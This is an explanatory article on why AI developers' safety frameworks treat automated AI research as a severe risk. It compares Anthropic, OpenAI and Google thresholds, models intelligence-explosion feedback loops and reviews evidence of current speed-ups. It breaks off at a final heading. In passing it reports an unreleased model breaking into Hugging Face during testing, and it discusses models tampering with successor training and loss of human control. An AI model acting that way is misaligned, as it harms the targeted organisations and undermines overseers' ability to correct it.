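# Why accelerating AI research is treated as a catastrophic risk in its own right

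## What the safety frameworks say about faster AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next. If enough of that work passes to machines, AI may start to improve faster, and the better systems may then take over still more of the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, each list this prospect among the severe risks of their own technology, in the same documents that deal with chemical and biological weapons. Yet OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

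Any danger from faster AI research must come from what the extra speed leads to, since nobody dies just because a model arrives in March instead of September. A model that helps someone brew a pathogen, by contrast, can harm people more directly. All three companies have written down what they think the extra speed leads to, and on a close reading their views differ.

### How a safety framework works

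A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names severe risks, the levels of AI ability that signal them, and the safeguards it will put in place once its models reach those levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses "catastrophic" risks, a term Anthropic reserves for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and covers its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document.

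The safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards once reached. OpenAI first runs automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability, sometimes followed by slower studies with outside experts. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the results to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the committee also assesses a report on the planned safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or tighter conditions. The company's leadership then decides. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

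A recent cybersecurity case shows a safety framework in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra and made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% extra computing. Part of the reason was the breach in the title, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level and set out stronger safeguards for release.

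Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind works under, calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each one so that a model doesn't cross the main threshold unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

Anthropic loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to carrying out the second list on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

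In these frameworks, misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Alignment is the work of preventing misalignment. A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about the other. For example, a filter that stops a model from explaining nerve agents won't stop it from quietly tampering with the training of its successor. Google also refers to structural risk, which is danger from how AI changes competition, institutions or the balance of power, with no single user or misaligned system at fault.

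Acceleration here means a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. People often also use the word for a rise in researchers' productivity, which is different because a team may write its code ten times faster and still wait just as long for the computers to run the experiment.

### The thresholds as they now stand

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4, which replaced the May version on 8 July 2026. Google's comes from version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's comes from version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and is the least settled. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because, as Constantin reported, it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra. On 18 November it published safeguards for research, use by its own staff and outside release, according to a Japanese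 news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It is unclear how far these measures replace the older framework, so OpenAI's row in the table is best read as provisional.

| Developer and text | Name of the category | Thresholds | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Automated R&D in key domains | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress runs at double the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Fast progress in key fields could threaten international security and upset the global balance of power; automated AI research could also make the other listed threats develop very quickly |
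| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | AI Self-improvement | High: as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in one fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months | High: self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so preparations must be well advanced. Critical: new risks could emerge faster than current oversight can handle, including risks to human control |
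| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Machine learning R&D, within a joint domain called "ML R&D and Misalignment" | Acceleration level 1: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation level 1: the model can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Society could become less able to manage AI risks, which would feed misuse, misalignment and structural risks; whoever gained free access to such a model could reach much stronger capabilities in a short time |

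Anthropic's doubled rate of progress has been the hardest to define. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean progress in either AI capabilities or researchers' output. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant capabilities and gave a numerical example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. These gains compound, so two normal years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A doubled rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

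Baseline months are a convenient unit for such comparisons. One baseline month is the amount of AI progress that a month would bring without AI's help in research. At Anthropic's threshold, a calendar year brings 24 baseline months of progress.

The July revision dealt with a subtler problem, which was that progress could meet the threshold without speeding up. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress only with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to research. If growth in chips and spending slowed and AI help exactly made up the difference, progress might be twice as fast as it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions. The trend must also seem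 likely to bring further acceleration, whereas the earlier version required only that it could. Anthropic wants to detect the onset of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. It concedes that a usable test for this has been difficult to write.

The stricter wording misses the case in which AI already does half the work of progress but the overall pace has not risen. That omission matters to someone worried mainly about how dependent a company has become on its own models, but much less to someone worried about speed.

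Anthropic can also meet the threshold by forecast, since the policy covers a doubling that it observes or expects, and it has now done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model had met it. The two statements are compatible because this threshold concerns the direction of a whole research programme, unlike thresholds for bioweapons or hacking, which concern what one model can help someone do.

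OpenAI's High level is about how much a model helps staff, and a model could reach it without AI progress getting any faster. Critical has what OpenAI calls a leading indicator, the superhuman research agent, and a lagging one, the fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's example of the speed-up is a generational improvement, like the step from its model o1 to its model o3, in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. A year at that speed would bring five years of progress at the 2024 pace. This is far more extreme than what Anthropic describes, and OpenAI requires it to last several months before the lagging indicator is met.

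Google doesn't say how much faster than "historical rates" counts as "substantially" faster, or which years to compare with. A model also reaches the acceleration level only once it has already produced the speed-up. However, Google can judge both of its levels partly from how its own research is going, rather than from tests alone. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does. It couldn't assume the same about people trying to build a weapon, for example.

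A developer could therefore cross one framework's threshold while still being well short of another's. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress from its 2024 level, Anthropic's test would probably be met and OpenAI's lagging indicator would not. Whether Google's was met would depend on how one adverb in it is interpreted.

### Four different reasons

The reasons in the table's last column can be reduced to four. They overlap, and a company may have reasons it hasn't written down, but each is a separate claim about the world.

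**Oversight falls behind.** This is OpenAI's main reason for concern about faster AI research. Developers need time to test a model, write reports and meet to decide how to respond. If capabilities arrive several times faster and this work doesn't speed up, OpenAI expects its current practices to become "insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks". Anthropic gave a similar reason when it first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, saying that advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address the risks. In its current policy, that sentence appears only in the record of past changes. Google has a broader concern, that society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it could fall behind.

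Safety checks can speed up too. Google says it may run its early-warning tests more often if the rate of progress reduces its safety margin, and automated tests are easy to repeat. But this helps more with the parts of oversight that machines can do than with the work of committees, outside reviewers and legislatures.

**Other dangers come sooner.** Anthropic makes this point most plainly, writing that AI research alone could speed up capabilities until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Those threats are chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned systems. This concern applies even if oversight works, because a developer could test every model perfectly and on time and the world would still have fewer years to prepare for engineered pathogens.

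Google's argument is mostly about theft. It gives its detailed reasons when explaining how well a developer should protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A thief with enough computing power who stole a model at the automation level could use it to quickly build something much more dangerous than the one they stole. Google is less concerned about theft at the acceleration level, because it expects the speed-up there to come from many models working inside a company's own systems, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.

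OpenAI also says that new capabilities and risks would emerge faster, but as part of its argument that oversight would fail.

**Control may be lost.** OpenAI is the developer that names this risk explicitly. It introduces the whole category by saying that self-improvement could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems", and it lists control again among the risks that oversight might miss at the Critical level. The worry is that if AI systems design, train and test their successors, people may no longer understand the process well enough to correct it, even if it runs at an ordinary speed.

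Anthropic does not give this as a reason for its automated-research threshold. Its separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings describes models that could manipulate how developers train their successors. Anthropic does raise the worry again in its recommendations to the industry, because by the time a developer reaches the research threshold, AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety. Zinner also quotes a warning to investors in the November filing that Anthropic may lose so much visibility into some of its processes that people find them hard to understand and control. Google's position is somewhere in between. It puts machine learning research and misalignment in one domain and says that the first can heighten the second, but does not explain how.

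Only Anthropic develops the argument that faster research could shift the balance of power. Its risk category covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Anthropic tests for AI research "for now" because that field suits current systems and is easier to assess. In 2024 it also said that automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other fields, so AI research is watched partly as a proxy for research in general. A state or company could shift the balance by carrying out its plans much faster than its rivals could respond, even without a misaligned system or a criminal user. Google mentions structural risks but doesn't specify them, and OpenAI's entry on self-improvement doesn't address the subject.

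OpenAI's reason for the High level is different in kind from these four. It says that the large investments in safety research, operations and security needed at Critical take time, so significant progress on them should be visible by this earlier point. It does not say there that a model which works like a good assistant engineer is dangerous. A reader can accept this reason for preparing early while doubting that any model will ever reach Critical.

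### One category or three

The three entries could reasonably be treated as the same risk under different names. Each company has a test for full automation and a test for pace, and each starts from the observation that capabilities would arrive faster. OpenAI and Google also both refer to Anthropic's policy in their documents. A single category might work well for a regulator deciding what developers should measure and disclose.

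Each reason for the listing has to be judged separately, because an objection can defeat one and leave the rest untouched. If rival developers always caught up within a few months, no company or state could gain a lasting advantage, and Anthropic's argument about the balance of power would lose much of its force. OpenAI's argument about oversight would still hold, and the problem it describes might be worse, since several developers would then be moving too fast to check. Similarly, if alignment turned out to be easy, there would be less reason to worry about control, but no less reason to worry about engineered pathogens arriving early.

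This mistake usually appears in sentences that have "the labs" as their subject and give a single reason. A related mistake is to apply one company's threshold to another. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice its own baseline, so Anthropic's determination in November does not mean that OpenAI's Critical level is near. It also does not mean that machines can now replace Anthropic's researchers, which is the other half of Anthropic's threshold. The company wrote in the same week that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so.

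## How automated research would speed up AI progress

Three of the companies' four reasons for concern depend on automation making AI improve faster. The fourth, the worry about losing control, applies at any speed. Researchers disagree about how certain it is that automation would speed up progress. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines still, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good but dispute that an explosion would be certain.

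The argument is that automating AI research would create a feedback loop. As AI systems take over research tasks, more research gets done. That research makes the next AI systems more capable, so they can take over more tasks, though any of these steps can fail.

### Where the chain can break

Tasks that only people can do may limit how much automation speeds up research. Suppose AI does 90% of research work almost instantly and people must do the other 10%. If research needs every kind of task in fixed proportion, moving all the researchers onto the remaining 10% increases output at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI are running. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this ceiling as the strictest case of a more general one. The ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work, so the speedup depends heavily on how fast the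 human share shrinks.

Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing may be slow to automate. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants thought that AI systems could easily produce many research ideas but that telling good ones from bad was hard. That evidence is already becoming outdated, as Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison from April 2026 in which a Claude model beat human researchers 64% of the time at making research decisions.

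Adding researchers, human or artificial, also doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries. A thousand copies of one model will probably have many of the same ideas, and some ideas have to wait for the results of others. The easy gains run out too. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, which helped a good deal but can only be discovered once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automated researchers could outweigh this effect so heavily that it becomes "perhaps only a minor friction", though it concedes that they would still have to run experiments. The paper gives no calculation to support this judgement, and attempts to calculate the effect give much less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

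A better algorithm may do little without a bigger computer. Tadepalli describes how Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. If this is how algorithms work, a company with brilliant automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms suited to big computers because they knew big computers were coming. Automated researchers without that prospect might look for other kinds of algorithms.

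The last step, from better models back to better automation, may work only for some kinds of research. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already reaches half its theoretical maximum speed, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it can, and then the remaining parts limit progress.

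### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Anthropic makes this point in the same footnote as its 81-fold example, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year.

If AI doubles every researcher's output and nothing else changes, one year brings at most two years' worth of better algorithms, a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Chip factories haven't sped up, so computing power still triples, and the total gain is 27-fold. That equals 18 months of progress at the baseline rate. Anthropic's threshold requires 24 months' worth in a year, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach it, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.

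Even 18 months is too high an estimate, because research depends on more than researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that leading developers spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power. Under a standard economic assumption, labour then has a weight of one third, so doubling it multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. Algorithms would improve roughly fourfold in the year instead of threefold. Combined with the usual tripling of computing power, this gives about 12-fold progress, equal to between 13 and 14 months at the baseline rate. On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by only about an eighth.

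### When progress feeds on itself

These calculations leave out the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Economists who study this loop use a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful AI a given amount of computing power provides, and cumulative research input is all the relevant research done so far. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research input makes the software four times as efficient.

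Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so research effort grows in step with efficiency. Whether progress speeds up follows in four steps:

1. One doubling of cumulative research buys r doublings of efficiency. A single doubling of efficiency therefore needs cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
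2. The next doubling of efficiency needs the total to grow by the same factor again, from a starting point that is already 2^(1/r) times higher. It takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one.
3. Efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so research now proceeds twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

At r = 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research as the last. That research is done twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. At r = 2, it needs only 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. Each doubling is faster than the last only if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take the times shown below.

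| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.83 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Small differences in r around 1 matter much more over many doublings than over the first few. At r = 2, the formula fits an infinite number of doublings into 41 months, which is impossible in practice. Ho and Whitfill point out that this kind of model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, whereas real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. The value of r could also fall as the best ideas run out. The formula is better for predicting whether progress would speed up than for predicting how far it would go.

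### What the estimates show

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Tadepalli collects several such estimates, including one from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, one from Ege Erdil and two colleagues, and one from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

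| Estimate | Data and method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Efficiency doubling times in several domains, compared with growth in research inputs | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, with published papers standing in for research input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
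| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision, same method | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Growth in AI efficiency, mainly the falling computing cost of a given test score, divided by growth in developers' staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above that, and that estimate is the easiest to overturn. Ho and Whitfill based it on a count of papers on language processing and deep learning, which misses ideas that came from elsewhere. When they instead used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022, they got an r of about 0.96. Their results for the same technology therefore imply a feedback loop that accelerates or one that slowly fades, depending on how they measure research. They think their input measures could understate r, since academic research probably grew more slowly than AI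 companies did.

Tadepalli's estimate is the most recent and the most relevant to automation, because it mostly measures the cost of running a trained model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. Tadepalli requires r to be above 1 and adds a second condition, that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli tests this second condition with measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. The condition looks easily met, with a central value of 3.45 where 1 would be enough. When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, since the result depends on ranges chosen to span some weak and conflicting data. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI efficiency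 is improving.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as a whole. Taking r as 1, they calculated that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise research output by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic employees estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. That implies about 9% a point, and the researchers consider the fourfold figure too high. The loop was therefore probably not self-sustaining up to the middle of 2026. But the researchers also think the return per point has been rising, so an average over that period could easily understate the return for the latest models.

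### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

All of this assumes that automated researchers can make up for a shortage of any other resource, most obviously computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. In the interview study, compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews.

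Ho and Whitfill show that a computing bottleneck could keep AI progress from accelerating. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in research, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed chips raises research effort by only 26%, so r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. The highest central estimate is 1.89. At that value, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, whereas without the bottleneck it would take 28% less time.

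That calculation assumes extra labour always helps somewhat. Epoch AI has also raised a stronger objection, that labour and computing power might be complements, like drivers and taxis, so that more of one soon becomes useless without more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, AI labour can keep raising output even if computing power never grows, but if it is below 1, fixed computing power sets a ceiling that depends heavily on the exact value. If the two inputs start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 means that unlimited labour can at most double research output, while an elasticity of 0.83 allows a 32-fold increase. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) arrives at a ceiling of about 30 on one standard assumption, which would still allow research to speed up greatly before computing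 power stopped further gains.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, computing prices and estimated computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and companies responded by using a lot more of it per researcher, so the two are probably substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

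A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models a company is currently building, so Whitfill and Wu then counted only experiments of that size. Because those models have grown enormously, such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

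The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used one third as much computing for research as for training in every year. If the true ratio was constant but not one third, this assumption would not make the estimates wrong. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. They consider the second more vulnerable because their assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

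Past growth in computing power is some evidence against the strongest form of the bottleneck. Since the early 2010s, the computing power available for experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers. If the two were close complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless by now. This argument is much weaker if the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, because that number may hardly have changed.

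*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* raises a different problem. An elasticity describes how inputs combine at one moment, but an explosion happens over time, and better algorithms might reduce the compute each experiment needs and so raise the ceiling on progress. Whitfill and Wu answer that, at least for a company that keeps building the largest models it can, better algorithms also make frontier models effectively larger, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. This answer is weaker if small experiments can reliably predict what will work in large models and automated researchers become better at making those predictions.

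*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a more recent overview, also leaves open whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible. The limited data available suggest that it isn't if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it does. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover.

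Even a firm bottleneck would mainly limit software progress on a fixed set of chips. Better AI also brings in more money to buy chips, and it might help design them. Cunningham and colleagues include these feedback loops in their theory but expect them to run more slowly. The 2026 overview cites a finding that automating software and hardware research together could in principle trigger an explosion despite bottlenecks.

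### One-off speed-ups

A speed-up from AI measures how much faster research is getting done now, which isn't enough to show that progress will run away. Runaway growth requires each improvement to speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, which happens when r is above 1. People often infer an explosion from the speed-up alone, without considering these diminishing returns. Anthropic's November statement is easy to misread this way, since a company can reach double the normal pace of progress whether r is above or below 1.

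Suppose research effort doubles once, r is 1, and there is no further feedback. If other research inputs keep growing as before, software efficiency ends up one doubling ahead of where it would have been. At Anthropic's example rate of a tripling each year, that is a gain of about eight months. Software efficiency keeps this lead but goes back to growing at its earlier rate.

A larger jump in research effort can be alarming even when the feedback loop is weak. Suppose r = 0.5, so progress is bound to slow, and software has been doubling in efficiency every 12 months. If full automation suddenly quadruples research effort, the next doubling takes 3 months, the second takes 6, the third takes 12, and later ones take longer still. The developer therefore makes two years' worth of software gains, at the old pace, in the first nine months, and any safety work that cannot be hurried has only that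 long to keep up.

Companies could also get several such jumps in a row as successive models automate different parts of research. From the outside, this might look like self-sustaining growth for a long time, and it would make little practical difference that it wasn't until the jumps stopped. Davidson and Houlden guess a 60% chance of a software explosion fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only a 20% chance of it fitting in more than ten. Three years of progress in one would pass Anthropic's test of pace but not OpenAI's fivefold test. However, OpenAI requires that speed for only several months, so a burst that soon ended could still pass.

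## How far AI has already sped up AI research

In its November filing, Anthropic makes a claim about the present, so judging that claim takes measurement as well as theory. The available measures range from employees' guesses about their own productivity to the rate at which the models improve. Measures closer to that rate are better evidence of acceleration, because an engineer can easily produce more code without making the models improve faster.

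### Staff estimates and lines of code

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. *When AI builds itself*, a June report from the Anthropic Institute, gives this result but says the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant.

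A fourfold gain in employee productivity would be enormous if taken literally. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests it could mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

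Code output can be measured directly. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work, and every result takes a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work and produce twice as many results, with twice as much code. Readers raised this point in response to Thomas Kwa of METR, who had tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for research. A rise that large therefore means that people are now using code for things they would previously have done without.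 In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of research labour, because nobody was going to spend four years on them.

The most common mistake in this area is to equate more code or more experiments with faster progress. A claim about the pace of AI shows this mistake when it includes a number of lines, tokens or agent-hours but no measure of how much the models improved.

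The critics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* made much the same objection to the June report. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". The magazine also pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before, which gave it a motive to sound impressive.

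Anthropic did not respond when the magazine asked about the charge of overstatement, but its report addresses part of the criticism. In it, Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. Anthropic also admits that people have become a bottleneck because they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Its account of what research consists of is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that progress has become faster. On the evidence available in June, Giansiracusa's case was stronger than Anthropic's.

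### Agents inside OpenAI

Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked until June. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

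eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures show how much work researchers hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends three hours on a dead end adds three hours to the total.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether AI agents had done what researchers asked, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still decide which ideas to pursue.

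The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI warns that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase, and it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its activity figures. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. This may be better evidence of a real change than the experiment count, since agents seem to have removed a source of delay in research.

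### Trials and tests

Unlike usage figures, a controlled trial can show what would have happened without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 have long been superseded, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to discount surveys in which staff estimate how much AI speeds them up.

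METR's follow-up trial, reported in February 2026, gave a different result. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Neither trial covered AI research at a leading company, and both predate the current models. Developers' reluctance to work without AI would make such a trial even harder to run today.

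Anthropic's tests are closer to AI research. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another test, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

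In an Anthropic test of research judgement cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. This result is less impressive than it appears because Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, another Claude model acting as judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

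The best-known general measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Anthropic's June report gave the earlier doubling time as seven months, so doubling now takes about half as long.

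The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The main weakness of the time-horizon measurements is the choice of tasks. Most have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models directly on such tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a task much more like open-ended research, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Long time horizons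 are therefore good evidence that AI can take over the engineering in AI research, but much weaker evidence that it can choose what to research.

### How fast the models are improving

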